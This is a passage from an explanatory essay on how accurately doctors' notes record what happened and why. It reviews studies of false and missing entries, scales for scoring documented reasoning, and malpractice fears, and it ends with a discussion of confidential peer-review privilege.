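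After two visits, the researchers showed each clinician how their notes compared with the recordings and coached them by phone. In two more visits by actors, fictitious entries fell from 18% to 16%, and the rate of undocumented actions did not change significantly overall. This part of the study had no comparison group, so the small improvement may have had another cause. Fictitious entries were still at 16% even though these clinicians had volunteered, knew that actors would be coming and had seen their own false entries in a report. They reported suspecting an actor in only 19 visits, though they often did not answer the question, so most seem not to have been on guard. A clinician who makes false entries under those conditions is probably not deliberately deciding on each one.

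Error rates in this field depend on what the researchers divide by. Dresselhaus, Luck and Peabody (2002), in *The ethical problem of false positives*, sent actors to 20 physicians at two VA medical centers for 160 visits, and relied on the actors' structured reports of what had happened. They found false entries for 6.4% of the items they measured. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by the same group for the claim that nearly a third of recorded examination maneuvers do not occur. Both figures can be right, because the 6.4% is a share of everything on the researchers' list, including history, treatment and many items that no doctor claimed to have done, while the larger figure is a share of only the examinations that doctors wrote down.

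The share of written entries that observers could confirm is the better number for comparison with the emergency residents. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, reviewed research published between 1975 and 2004. In three of the studies, they could calculate how often a recorded action had taken place. The median across the different actions was 86%, compared with 53.2% for the residents. The difference may not be due to electronic templates, which spread after those studies, because the older research covered different actions, such as measuring blood pressure and prescribing, and Berdahl and colleagues chose sections where they expected problems.

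### What goes missing

The older studies are more useful for identifying what notes leave out. In one, British general practitioners' records included 83% of the blood pressure measurements that the recordings picked up, but only 31% of the conversations about smoking and 29% of those about alcohol. In a large study of Ohio family doctors, records included 92% of laboratory tests but only 8% of dietary advice. Doctors tend to record things that produce a number or an order more often than things they only discuss with patients.

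Not every omission is a fault, because colleagues need a summary rather than a transcript. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, therefore graded what people said before checking whether it was in the note. They filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two hospitals in Australia. A senior clinician marked each point of discussion as major, minor or not significant, and other clinicians reviewed the grades. A major point was one whose absence from the note would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery.

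Of 1,230 major points, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, omitted 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. (The paper's abstract gives the share omitted as 32.4%, but that figure includes the contradictions.) The contradictions could be serious. A surgeon said a urinary drain should come out, but the note recorded that it was to stay in. A patient complained that she still felt nauseous, but her note read "Denies nausea or vomiting."

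On these rounds a senior doctor usually led the discussion while an intern, a doctor in the first year after medical school, wrote the note. The interns' accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and those with more months of experience were no more accurate. Because the surgeons leading the discussion didn't write the notes themselves, they may not have known how much of what they said was left out.

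Omissions from ward-round notes followed a different pattern from the false entries in the emergency departments. The notes left out 40.6% of minor points, but also 28.3% of major ones. A clinician who learns to ignore the irrelevant parts of a note will therefore avoid many of the false entries but still lack important information that was left out.

These percentages cannot be used to compare how common omissions and inventions are on a ward round. Treloar and colleagues started from the conversation and looked for each point in the note. If an intern wrote "heart sounds normal" and nobody had mentioned or examined the heart, their method would not have counted it. Berdahl and colleagues mainly started from the note, and their main results concern unsupported claims.

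*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared 11 clinicians' notes from 49 recorded VA visits with transcripts, to find both what the notes added and what they left out. More notes fully covered the problems that the clinician had raised than those the patient had raised. The numbers were 24 and 15 for physical problems, and 45 and 22 for psychological and social problems. The researchers suggest several explanations for the omissions, including that the clinician forgot, did not recognize the problem, or thought someone had already dealt with it.

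Nearly half of the notes referred to information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The researchers think templates probably contributed to these discrepancies. Some of the information may have been invented, but some may be accurate, because the reviewers worked from transcripts, which would not show a doctor examining a patient's ankles without speaking.

The same reviewers scored the notes on a five-point scale, and the results show why these faults are hard to spot by reading the notes alone. The notes scored highest for being internally consistent (4.6), comprehensible (4.5) and succinct (4.5), which a reader can judge from the page. They scored lowest for accuracy (4.0) and thoroughness (3.7), the two qualities that the reviewers had to check against the transcript. Even the 4.0 for accuracy seems high, given that nearly half the notes contained something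 unverifiable.

### What an observer can verify

A recording can show whether the doctor asked about chest pain, and an observer can see whether she used a stethoscope. Checking whether the lungs were clear, however, would require a second doctor to examine the same patient, which none of these studies arranged. Berdahl and colleagues excluded 272 examined systems, about 16% of the total, because the notes on them contained nothing an observer could confirm. They also left out the psychiatric examination, where a typical entry is "normal affect."

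The observers' own methods have gaps. In one study reviewed by Hrisos and colleagues, video recordings captured a median of 48% of the content of the consultation, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the action. In another, observers agreed perfectly on some actions and poorly on others. All the studies in the review covered only actions that an observer could mark yes or no, such as taking a blood pressure or asking about smoking.

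Even a perfect recording shows only what people said. In one ward round, someone reported 20 mL from a patient's abdominal drain, but the figure in the note was 280 mL. Treloar and colleagues list this as an error in the note, and it may well be one. But an intern could also have heard the wrong figure and written down the right one from the fluid chart.

These methods also don't show whether a doctor knew that an entry was false. The VA researchers could not tell whether clinicians were aware of the differences between what was said and what they wrote. AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011), a US government agency's summary of a 2008 survey, reports that more than half of the physicians surveyed had done things such as recording information they had not obtained themselves or writing notes on patients they had not seen. Doctors therefore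 make at least some of these entries knowingly, but the category is broad and includes a doctor who copies down what a reliable colleague told her.

A doctor's reasons are harder to check than her actions, because she can make a decision without saying or doing anything an observer would notice. The ward-round study came closest to checking reasons, since surgeons sometimes think aloud. But it counted spoken decision-making, as distinct from the final decision, as a minor point, so a note could record every major point correctly without explaining any decision. The notes omitted 40.6% of minor points, and the paper does not report how many of the omitted points were reasons.

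The doctor in the earlier example put off an X-ray because the machine was broken, but her note cited the clear chest and lack of fever. An observer with the emergency department checklist would see her listen to the chest and mark the examination as confirmed. An actor's recorder would pick up the question about fever. If she also told the patient that the X-ray could wait because the chest was clear, a reviewer would find that the note matched the transcript, and the recording would count as evidence for a reason that had not affected her decision.

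The VA researchers suggest that future studies interview clinicians about how they wrote particular notes. An interviewer could ask this doctor why she waited, and she might mention the machine. She might instead repeat what she wrote, either to protect herself or because, weeks later, she remembers the note better than the decision.

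## How much clinical reasoning reaches the page

A reader can see whether a note gives a reason, even when nobody can tell whether that reason was the real one. Researchers have built scales to measure whether notes give reasons, first for medical students and later for practicing doctors.

### Scoring an assessment

Raters typically look for a short summary of the patient's problem, a ranked list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), the evidence for and against the leading one, and a plan that follows from them. In *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists*, Kotwal, Klimpl and colleagues (2019) introduced CRANAPL, a nine-item scale for hospitalists, the doctors who specialize in caring for hospital patients. Five items score 0 if absent, 1 if present without an explanation and 2 if the doctor explains them. The other four score 1 if present, so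 the maximum is 14.

Suppose a hospitalist writes this invented assessment:

> A 74-year-old woman fainted when she got out of bed after three days of vomiting. The cause is probably dehydration, because her blood pressure drops sharply when she stands, but an abnormal heart rhythm is also possible. We will give her intravenous fluids and monitor her heart overnight.

| Item | Score | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
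| Summary of the problem | 2 of 2 | Links the faint to standing up and to the vomiting |
| Leading diagnosis | 2 of 2 | Dehydration, with the drop in blood pressure as evidence |
| Uncertainty | 1 of 1 | "Probably" |
| Alternative diagnoses | 1 of 2 | Names one, with no evidence for or against it |
| Plan for diagnosis | 1 of 2 | Heart monitor, with no explanation |
| Plan for treatment | 1 of 2 | Fluids, with no explanation |
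| Expected length of stay | 0 of 1 | Absent |
| Where she will go afterwards | 0 of 1 | Absent |
| Possible move to a higher level of care | 0 of 1 | Absent |

The total is 8. A more generous rater might say that the reasons for the fluids and the monitor are obvious, and give 10.

The doctor could gain another point by adding that a heart problem is less likely because the heart tracing was normal. She would get the point even if she had never looked at the tracing, because the raters in this study saw only the assessment and plan, which the researchers had copied into a separate document. The score would also stay at 8 if her real reason for keeping the patient overnight was that the patient lives alone. A high score shows that the doctor wrote down an argument, but the argument may be false or may not have affected her decision.

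### Hospitalists in Maryland

Kotwal and colleagues used CRANAPL to score notes that hospitalists wrote between 2014 and 2017 when admitting patients to three Maryland hospitals. They chose patients with fever, abdominal pain, or fainting and dizziness, because these symptoms have many possible causes and are prone to misdiagnosis. They left out patients whose diagnosis the emergency department had already confirmed, and took at most three notes from each doctor. That left 285 notes by 120 hospitalists, and two of the researchers scored every note.

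The average score was 6.4 out of 14. The raters' totals agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scale has no pass mark, so the study does not report what share of notes had adequate reasoning. The scores for individual items are more informative. Where the table gives a range, the two raters differed.

| Item | Absent | Present, not explained | Present and explained |
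| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of the problem | 14–17% | 15–31% | 52–72% |
| Leading diagnosis | 46–48% | 22–25% | 27–33% |
| Alternative diagnoses | 39–41% | 22–24% | 37% |
| Plan for diagnosis | 14–20% | 46–49% | 34–37% |
| Plan for treatment | 19–38% | 41–48% | 22–33% |

Most hospitalists summarized the problem and wrote down their plan. But nearly half of the notes had no leading diagnosis, and only about three in ten had one with an explanation. Some of these omissions may reflect real uncertainty, since a doctor admitting a patient with an unexplained fever may not yet favor any diagnosis. Raters can also agree on totals while disagreeing on details. On the treatment item, one rater found no treatment plan in 19% of notes and the other found none in 38%.

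The low average partly reflects a demanding scale. Hardly any doctors estimated the length of stay or mentioned a possible move to a higher level of care, and most did not discuss where the patient would go afterwards. Scales for students usually leave these items out. Without them, the hospitalists averaged about 6 out of 11. Kotwal and colleagues also note that doctors may have considered a missing item without writing it down.

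Longer assessments scored higher. The assessment and plan averaged 380 words in the top-scoring quarter of notes and 167 in the lowest-scoring quarter. After the researchers adjusted for hospital and type of complaint, the link was no longer quite statistically significant (P = 0.065). There is probably some link, because explanations take words. A hospital that shortens its notes by word count alone could therefore lose explanations as well as padding.

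### Residents in New York and Cincinnati

In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025), Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues studied admission notes by internal medicine residents at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. They wanted to train software to give residents feedback, so they first needed people to score the notes.

The raters used two parts of the Revised-IDEA scale, each scored from 0 to 2. For the differential diagnosis, a resident got 2 by naming at least two specific diagnoses and saying which was more likely. A category such as "cardiac" did not count. The other part scored the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. The note about the woman who fainted would get 2 for its differential diagnosis but probably only 1 for explanation, because the doctor gives no evidence about the heart rhythm.

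Schaye and colleagues treat a score of 2 as high quality. These are the shares of notes that reached it:

| Notes | Number | Differential diagnosis | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYU, 2020–21 | 700 | 62% | 53% |
| NYU, 2023 | 155 | 35% | 40% |
| Cincinnati, 2020–21 | 450 | 39% | 41% |
| Cincinnati, 2023 | 92 | 48% | 47% |

Across the four sets, 10% to 29% of the notes scored 0 for explanation. So most residents explained something, but in three of the sets fewer than half explained enough for the top score.

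Agreement between raters was again good, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.84. But the researchers tested agreement on only 76 notes at NYU and 20 at Cincinnati, and a single person rated each remaining note. Some of the differences between the sets may therefore be differences between raters. Schaye and colleagues do not explain the large fall at NYU.

NYU's language model did fairly well at picking out the best notes. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.89 for the top differential score and 0.85 for the top explanation score. It was close to guessing (0.57) at directly identifying a middling differential diagnosis. The researchers used small models, before they had access to ChatGPT-style systems cleared for patient data, so a current model might do better.

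At Cincinnati, a simpler program scored the differential diagnosis better than the language model did. It found the diagnoses in the text, counted them and checked for words that ranked them. A template could probably produce a differential that scores well by this method, just as templates supplied the body systems that US billing rules once counted. Schaye and colleagues intend their scores for feedback only, so residents have less reason to write for the score.

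### When a doctor leaves treatment unchanged

A new prescription creates an entry in the patient's coded data, but a decision not to prescribe usually doesn't. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is high and the doctor leaves the treatment unchanged. She may think that pain caused the reading, or know that the patient's readings at home are normal. The patient may have refused another pill, or the doctor may have overlooked the high reading. The coded fields for the visit could look the same in all four cases.

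*Persistent Cardiometabolic Health Gaps* used coded prescription and pharmacy data for 240,582 primary care patients at Sutter Health to find out why gaps in treatment had persisted. The researchers looked for patients who had not collected or taken a drug, and for clinicians who had not started one or raised the dose. Depending on the condition, they could not attribute 9% to 21% of the gaps to either side. Even when they could attribute a gap to the clinician, the data did not show the clinician's reasons. A doctor who relied on normal readings from home could count as having failed to treat. *Delayed Hypertension Diagnosis and Its Association With Cardiovascular Treatment and Outcomes* acknowledges the same difficulty, since its data did not include home readings, patients' preferences or clinicians' judgment.

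Written notes often leave out clinical reasoning they should contain. Chapman, Polgreen and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Associated With Discussing High Blood Pressure Readings in Clinical Notes*, studied University of Iowa patients who had a reading of at least 140/90 and no earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure. Clinicians discussed the high reading in their notes for 31% of visits. The figure was 70% in clinics related to primary care, where managing blood pressure is more clearly part of the job.

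Chapman and colleagues also found that clinicians were less likely to discuss a high reading if the patient had a fever, and much less likely if the patient had six or more other conditions. The doctor may have blamed the fever or spent the visit on something more urgent, but these are guesses about groups of patients, and no doctor in the study gave either as a reason.

*Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients* covered 162 patients in a remote monitoring program, which had sent their clinicians 552 alerts. If a clinician had changed nothing and recorded no reason, two physicians read the file and judged whether they could identify a clinical reason. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect). When the two physicians disagreed, the researchers counted the case as having a reason.

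That agreement covers only whether there was an identifiable reason. The reviewers also noted what they thought the reason was, but they had no fixed set of categories, so both could have said yes with different reasons in mind. Even if they were thinking of the same reason, it might not have been the clinician's. Rebuilding a decision this way can show that it was defensible, but it is weak evidence of why the clinician made it. The same problem affects *Barriers to Optimal Clinician Guideline Adherence*, in which researchers at Yale read the files of patients who had very high readings at two visits in a row and no prescription within 90 days. They sorted the cases into typical scenarios but had only the files to work from.

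Another way to learn clinicians' reasons is to ask at the time of the decision, which avoids relying on memory or on a stranger's reading of the file. ATHENA-HTN, a program that recommends blood pressure treatment, let clinicians tick a reason for not following its advice or type a comment. *Identifying Barriers to Hypertension Guideline Adherence Using Clinician Feedback* analyzed the responses 46 clinicians gave at 368 visits during a 15-month trial. But a clinician who didn't follow the advice because they were running late could still tick a more respectable reason, and the study has no responses from visits where clinicians gave no feedback.

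### Judgment that doctors can't put into words

Asking doctors about their reasoning works only if they know what it was. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can say, and his term "tacit knowledge" is now common in research on professional judgment. An experienced doctor may worry about a patient before she can explain what is wrong.

In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians and conducted four interviews about how much clinical reasoning gets into notes. One interviewee, a senior specialist in lung disease and critical care, described becoming concerned because of a subtle combination of signs, such as the patient's appearance and breathing effort, when there was little objective evidence of a problem. The physician said many such judgments were hard to document.

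On five-point scales, doctors in the survey rated their reliance on intuition at 3.62 and their reliance on explicit reasoning at 3.95, which suggests that they do not think of most of their reasoning as wordless. Another index averaged how much of their reasoning they consciously put into words and how much they wrote in their notes, and came to 3.21. That is slightly above the midpoint, but it can't be converted into a share of reasoning. The two measures would also be more useful separately, because a doctor may be able to explain a decision well and still not write the explanation down.

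The physicians said that notes often fail to capture uncertainty, context, changes over time and alternative diagnoses. Doctors could put much of this into words. A doctor who can tell a colleague that she considered an abnormal heart rhythm can also write it down, and about six in ten of the Maryland notes did include an alternative diagnosis. Where a note doesn't, the doctor may have lacked time or thought the alternative too obvious to mention.

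The lung specialist's unease is different. A doctor with that unease could write "Looks unwell, and I can't say why," which would be a faithful record but score badly on either scale. If an auditor insisted on a better reason, the doctor could probably produce one, but she might be working out afterwards what would have justified the decision, as the reviewers of the blood pressure files did.

This evidence is thin because it comes from a small preprint that relies on doctors' self-reports. Doctors can report that some of their reasoning is hard to express, but they are less able to say how much that reasoning affects their decisions. Yi and colleagues also started from the view that much reasoning never gets into the record, and designed their questions around it. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* similarly states, as background and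 without testing it, that diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic and less conscious with experience.

### Did templates and EHRs make notes worse?

Studies of written reasoning have not established whether templates and EHRs have made doctors write down less of their reasoning than they used to. All the scored notes from Maryland, New York and Cincinnati came from EHRs, so they show that reasoning is often missing from electronic notes but not whether paper notes contained more. The common complaint that doctors now record less is plausible, because a click can insert examination findings but not an explanation of a particular patient's illness. A proper test would score paper and electronic notes about similar patients on the same scale, or compare templated notes with free text.

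Colicchio and Cimino (2019), in *Clinicians’ reasoning as reflected in electronic clinical note-entry and reading/retrieval*, reviewed 23 interview-based and other qualitative or mixed-methods studies of how clinicians write and read electronic notes. Only three dealt with how clinicians decide what to document. Six looked at how they enter notes, and found that the software's design affects what they write. This doesn't establish that the software leads clinicians to explain less, since its design could also lead them to explain more. The review also found that clinicians read the assessment and plan more than any other part of the note, so missing reasoning there is likely to be noticed.

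The amount of new text rose in one study and fell in another. In the outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University, new text grew along with repeated text, so repetition had not replaced new writing. In the same university's intensive care unit, the amount of text that residents typed or dictated themselves fell by roughly 40% between 2017 and 2022, even though their notes got longer. The intensive care figures fit the complaint better, but neither study measured reasoning, and both began after the hospital had stopped using paper.

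*Assessing the quality of electronic medical records* found that weekly summaries were the weakest of six types of notes written by residents, and progress notes were the second weakest. The paper describes these as the notes that need careful reasoning, and it reports that some residents filled progress notes with data copied from the admission note. Copying may have replaced thinking in those cases. But summarizing a patient's week is also hard in a paper record, and residents might have done it badly there too.

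Other evidence makes the software a less likely cause. The three Maryland hospitals used the same EHR, yet their average scores ranged from 5.2 at the community hospital to 7.4 at one of the academic centers. Kotwal and colleagues suggest that academic hospitalists have fewer patients and so more time to write. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on a Multi-Dimensional Model*, doctors said EHRs helped them reason, partly because the software organizes the patient's data. This is opinion, and it concerns thinking more than writing. A doctor could reason better with an EHR and still write down less of her reasoning.

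## Fear of lawsuits and confidential case review

Doctors often blame billing rules, software and lawyers for long notes that explain little. A doctor who fears a lawsuit writes partly for a hostile reader who may see the note years later, already knowing that the patient came to harm.

Suppose the woman with the cough turns out to have lung cancer. Her lawyer will ask why nobody ordered an X-ray at the first visit. A doctor who anticipates that question can add findings that make the visit look thorough, such as "No night sweats, no swollen glands, not coughing up blood." The doctor can also leave out remarks a lawyer could use against her, such as "I considered an X-ray today but decided to wait" or "I'm not certain the drug is to blame." The next clinician then has more negative findings to read and knows less about the doctor's doubts.

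As Kuhn and colleagues point out, though, fear can also push a doctor to explain herself.

### What clinicians say about their own notes

In *Defensive healthcare practice*, Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 qualitative studies of how fear of lawsuits or complaints affects clinicians' work. The change clinicians mentioned most often was more documentation. They readily described defensive paperwork, but many could give few examples of defensive treatment, even though they believed it was common. A participant in a study of New Zealand midwives spoke of writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself." Danish family doctors singled out long lists of negative findings as particularly defensive.

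Clinicians blamed guidance and performance targets as well as lawsuits, and the Danish doctors complained about records the government required to judge quality. A line such as "no swollen glands" might protect a doctor in court and also satisfy an auditor or, under the old US rules, help justify her fee.

Few of the clinicians described lawsuits or complaints against themselves. Their fear was diffuse, and some of it may have come from hearsay about colleagues. Some rejected the idea of defensive medicine, and one called it a "scarecrow." Ten of the 17 studies covered obstetrics or midwifery, and only one came from the US. The reviewers also selected studies mainly about litigation or complaints, so participants may have talked about lawsuits more than they would have unprompted.

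Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency specialists in Türkiye with 128 complete responses. More than four-fifths of the doctors said malpractice concerns influenced how they kept records. Only 16.4% had been involved in a lawsuit themselves, but 78.1% had a colleague who had. More anxious doctors tended to score higher on a scale of "assurance" behaviors, with a correlation of 0.383. That scale combines documentation with tests, scans, consultations and other precautions, so the correlation does not show how closely anxiety is linked to documentation alone.

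The researchers distributed the survey through open professional networks and could not calculate a response rate. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may have been more likely to answer it.

Both the review and the survey rest on self-report. A doctor may sincerely believe that fear makes her write more, but she can't observe how long her notes would be without it. Self-reports are also weak evidence about omissions, because it is easier to admit to excessive thoroughness than to leaving something out. *A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry* (Hassanally, 2022) found that between one and two thirds of psychiatrists reported changing how they document for legal reasons, but that figure does not separate those who explained more from those who hid their doubts.

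### Notes under higher and lower legal risk

If legal risk makes doctors write more, those at greater risk should spend longer on their notes. Usage logs from 351 US outpatient health systems in 2019 allow a rough check. Clinicians in the quarter of states with the largest malpractice payouts spent no more time per day on documentation than clinicians elsewhere. The exception was the specialties most exposed to malpractice claims, where clinicians in high-payout states spent about 2.8 more minutes a day on notes.

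This is evidence against the idea that differences in local legal risk explain much of the documentation burden. It is weaker evidence against a general fear of lawsuits as the cause, because doctors in low-payout states may hear the same stories about lawsuits and write just as defensively. The logs also measure time, which is a poor guide to the length of a templated note.

Malpractice law varies more between countries than between US states, but countries also differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of lawsuits hard to isolate. Garcia and Crenner (2022), in *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians*, interviewed six emergency physicians in Kansas and six surgeons who did emergency work near Oslo. The Americans described documentation for legal protection as a burden, while the Norwegians found the idea foreign. But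 the Americans also brought up financial influences on the software 37 times, compared with six for the Norwegians. Garcia and Crenner cite research in which American doctors wrote longer notes than doctors in Australia and Singapore who used the same company's software. Either lawsuits or billing could explain that difference.

None of these comparisons examined whether notes written under greater legal risk contained more or less reasoning.

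### What helps or harms a legal defense

Malpractice cases give doctors some reason to worry about their notes. Ghaith, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, report that documentation problems play a part in 10% to 20% of US malpractice lawsuits. They cite earlier research in which 70% of claims involving documentation were about missing information and 22% were about inaccurate information.

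In the cases that Ghaith and colleagues describe, the missing information was specific, and a longer list of normal findings would not have helped the doctors. Those figures are therefore not necessarily a reason to write down everything. One doctor told a breathless patient to go to the emergency department but did not record the advice. The patient went home and died of a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctor settled for $2 million. In another case, a resident said that a neurologist had advised against further tests for a patient with a headache, who later died of a brain hemorrhage. The neurologist did not remember the conversation, and nobody had recorded it. The jury awarded the family $44 million.

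Standard forms were also less protective than doctors expected. A patient with a severe headache signed a form saying he was leaving against medical advice and accepted the risks. He died of a ruptured aneurysm several days later, and the lawsuit ended in a $9 million verdict. Despite the form, the court was not convinced that the physician had properly explained the danger or tried hard enough to make him stay.

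Template text can hurt a doctor's defense in a lawsuit because it can insert normal findings that the doctor never checked. Ghaith and colleagues give the examples of a note that records "no chest pain" for a patient who came in with chest pain, and one that says a patient with an amputation "moves all 4 extremities." Such errors may not affect the patient's care, but a lawyer can use them to persuade a jury that the doctor was careless throughout. *Copy and Paste At Your Own Risk*, a legal column in The Hospitalist, likewise warns that patients' lawyers love to point out errors in the record, including harmless ones.

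Copied text seldom features in malpractice cases. When it does, the insurer pays more often than not, according to a claims manager quoted in *Copy and Paste Risk* from CRICO, which insures Harvard's medical institutions against malpractice claims. CRICO puts the average payment in such cases at around $450,000, not significantly different from the average for other cases.

Records also matter in courts outside the US. *Fifteen Years of Orthopedic Malpractice Litigation in Türkiye* reports that high courts there frequently treat inadequate or inconsistent records as a critical weakness. The Turkish emergency doctors may therefore be right to worry about their notes, though writing more would not fix an inconsistency.

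The largest set of figures comes from CRICO's data division, Candello, which analyzed more than 65,000 US malpractice cases closed between 2014 and 2023. CRICO's *National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024) reports that 20% of the cases involved at least one documentation failure. The narrator of *Documentation Benchmark*, a CRICO podcast about the analysis, says that cases with a documentation failure had 140% higher odds of ending in a payment.

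A 140% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. For example, if a hypothetical 30% of cases without a documentation failure ended in payment, the odds would be 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 140% gives 72 to 70, or a probability of about 51%.

Poor documentation may not have caused all of that difference. The Betsy Lehman Center's *New report underscores the importance of documentation* notes that half of the cases with documentation failures involved severe injury or death, compared with 41% of the others, and insurers may be more willing to pay when the injury is severe. In Guarino and Tremont's *The Critical Role of Clinical Documentation in Medical Liability*, a CRICO physician suggests that illegible writing is a sign of poor documentation more generally. Doctors who keep poor notes might also give careless care, in which case better notes would not remove all of the extra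 risk.

The analysis could also be biased in the other direction, because it includes only patients who made a claim. If a lawyer reads a clear note and turns the patient away, the case never enters the database.

Guarino and Tremont say that the clinical reasoning was missing from the record in more than 10% of the cases with documentation failures, or a little over 2% of all cases. That is surprisingly low, given that nearly half of the Maryland admission notes had no leading diagnosis. The people who coded the claims may have marked reasoning as missing only when it mattered to the dispute.

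According to the insurer, leaving the doctor's reasoning out of the record significantly raises the odds that a malpractice case ends in a payment. In the podcast, CRICO's Jonathan Einbinder, also a practicing doctor, says a wrong decision is much more defensible if the doctor wrote down her thinking, including the other diagnoses she considered. If he is right, a doctor who tries to protect herself by leaving out her doubts and the options she rejected may be making a mistake.

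Malpractice risk gives doctors a reason to record an explanation, but not always a reason to record the true one. In the example of the broken X-ray machine, the note gives a clear chest as the reason, which would probably sound better in court than the truth. A patient's lawyer could challenge that reason only with other evidence, such as a repair log or a colleague's testimony.

### Two accounts of a car crash victim's pain

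*Prager v. Campbell Memorial Hospital*, summarized by Ghaith and colleagues, depended on two notes about the same visit. A man went to a hospital after a car crash. The triage nurse, who assesses patients when they arrive, recorded his main complaint as neck pain. The physician recorded that he complained only of upper back pain and had a normal neck examination. Scans of his head and the spine below his neck were reassuring, so the physician sent him home.

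The patient woke the next day with one arm paralyzed. A second evaluation found an unstable fracture in his neck, and he was left with permanent weakness in the arm. The court ruled in his favor based on the nurse's note, with a $9 million verdict.

On its own, the physician's note seems to support his decision. It records upper back pain, a normal neck examination and scans of the area that hurt. It looks bad only when read with the nurse's note, which gave the physician a reason to scan the neck and makes the normal examination harder to believe.

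We cannot tell from the two notes exactly what happened. The patient may have mentioned his neck to the nurse and only his back to the physician. The physician may have examined the neck and missed something, or recorded a normal examination he never did. The fracture made the nurse's version more convincing. Trial lawyers also know that jurors may trust a nurse over a doctor. Ghaith and colleagues quote legal teaching material that contrasts a busy physician's brief note with the fuller account of a nurse who spends more time with the patient.

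The physician needed to address the contradiction directly, because more routine findings would not have resolved it. He could perhaps have written, "The triage nurse recorded neck pain. He now says the pain is lower down, and his neck is not tender and moves freely." If that was true, it would have explained why he did not scan the neck, though the jury might still have found him negligent. If he could not truthfully have written it, reading the nurse's note might have led him to order the scan.

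Sometimes software logs contradict a physician's account. *Let's Be Honest* (Garcia, Ghiath and colleagues, 2022) describes a Florida lawsuit brought by a woman whose severe back pain came from compressed nerves at the base of her spine. The emergency physician said she had spent 15 minutes on a full examination, but court testimony put the evaluation at two to five minutes. The EHR log showed no 15-minute gap between computer entries, which counted strongly against the physician's account. The two sides settled confidentially, so the case never reached a verdict.

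Like the observers in the emergency department studies, the log could check what the doctor did but not what she was thinking.

### Why doctors may still write too much

These cases favor short notes that record important conversations, address contradictions and explain decisions. A doctor might accept this and still click the button that inserts a full normal examination into the note, because she does not know which patient will sue or over what.

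She also can't safely fill the gap later. In a case that Ghaith and colleagues describe, a patient died the day after an emergency visit. The physician then added to the record that the patient had refused a heart tracing and that he had examined the patient's calves. The additions may have been true, but data in the software showed when he made them. They looked like a cover-up, and he settled for $3 million. A doctor may therefore reasonably record anything that might matter before signing the note.

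Training and advice push her the same way. Feldman, a consultant to Candello, recalls learning in training that undocumented care didn't happen, and CMS put much the same maxim in its billing guide. One of CRICO's claims representatives tells doctors, "The more detailed your note, the better your defense," in the Guarino and Tremont article that also warns about contradictions caused by leftover template text. Both points are sensible, but the advice to write more detail is much easier to follow when the software can add it.

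Doctors also get little feedback on what kind of detail helps. Ghaith and colleagues say that physicians receive very little education on the legal side of documentation. Since most notes never reach a court, a doctor can pad her notes for years, and make her colleagues read the padding, without learning whether it would protect her.

### What confidential review protects

Hospitals have tried to let clinicians discuss cases candidly outside the patient's record. At a morbidity and mortality conference, clinicians discuss patients who died or suffered complications and ask what they could have done differently. In a form of peer review, a separate committee may review a doctor's decisions and recommend changes or discipline.

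Nearly every US state has a peer-review privilege, which generally lets hospitals withhold a review committee's proceedings and reports from someone suing for malpractice. Lawmakers reasoned that doctors would not criticize themselves or one another if a patient's lawyer could read the minutes. The details vary by state, and a morbidity and mortality conference may qualify only if the hospital set it up as the law requires. State privileges also do not necessarily apply in federal court, for example when a doctor sues a hospital for discrimination under federal law.

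The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added a federal privilege. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had recommended such protection in 1999. Under the Act, hospitals and clinicians can voluntarily send reports to a patient safety organization, which analyzes them to find ways to prevent harm. The privilege covers "patient safety work product," which includes reports and analyses a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization and the hospital's deliberations within its system for managing those reports.

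The Act does not protect the patient's medical record, billing information or other original records. A hospital cannot make an existing document confidential just by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. The privilege also has exceptions, including a narrow one for evidence of a crime.

Suppose the patient's cancer spreads during the delay caused by the broken X-ray machine. The doctor tells a protected review committee that she would have ordered the X-ray at once if the machine had been working, and the committee concludes that the clinic should have sent patients elsewhere.

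| Evidence | Can the patient's lawyer normally get it? |
| --- | --- |
| The clinical note giving the clear chest as the reason for waiting | Yes |
| The clinic's ordinary repair log | Yes |
| The doctor's testimony about why she waited | Yes |
| Minutes of what she told the committee | No |
| The committee's analysis of the delay | No |

The privilege does not allow the doctor to lie under oath, so if the lawyer asks why she waited, she must mention the machine. But a lawyer who has read only the note may not think to ask for the repair log. If the doctor repeats the note's explanation when she testifies, the lawyer can't use the minutes to contradict her.

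The review may help the clinic treat future patients more safely, but it doesn't correct the clinical note. Another doctor who later reads the file will still find the explanation about the clear chest. The hospital's faithful account of the decision is now in a document that neither the patient nor most of her doctors can see.

### Florida opens the records

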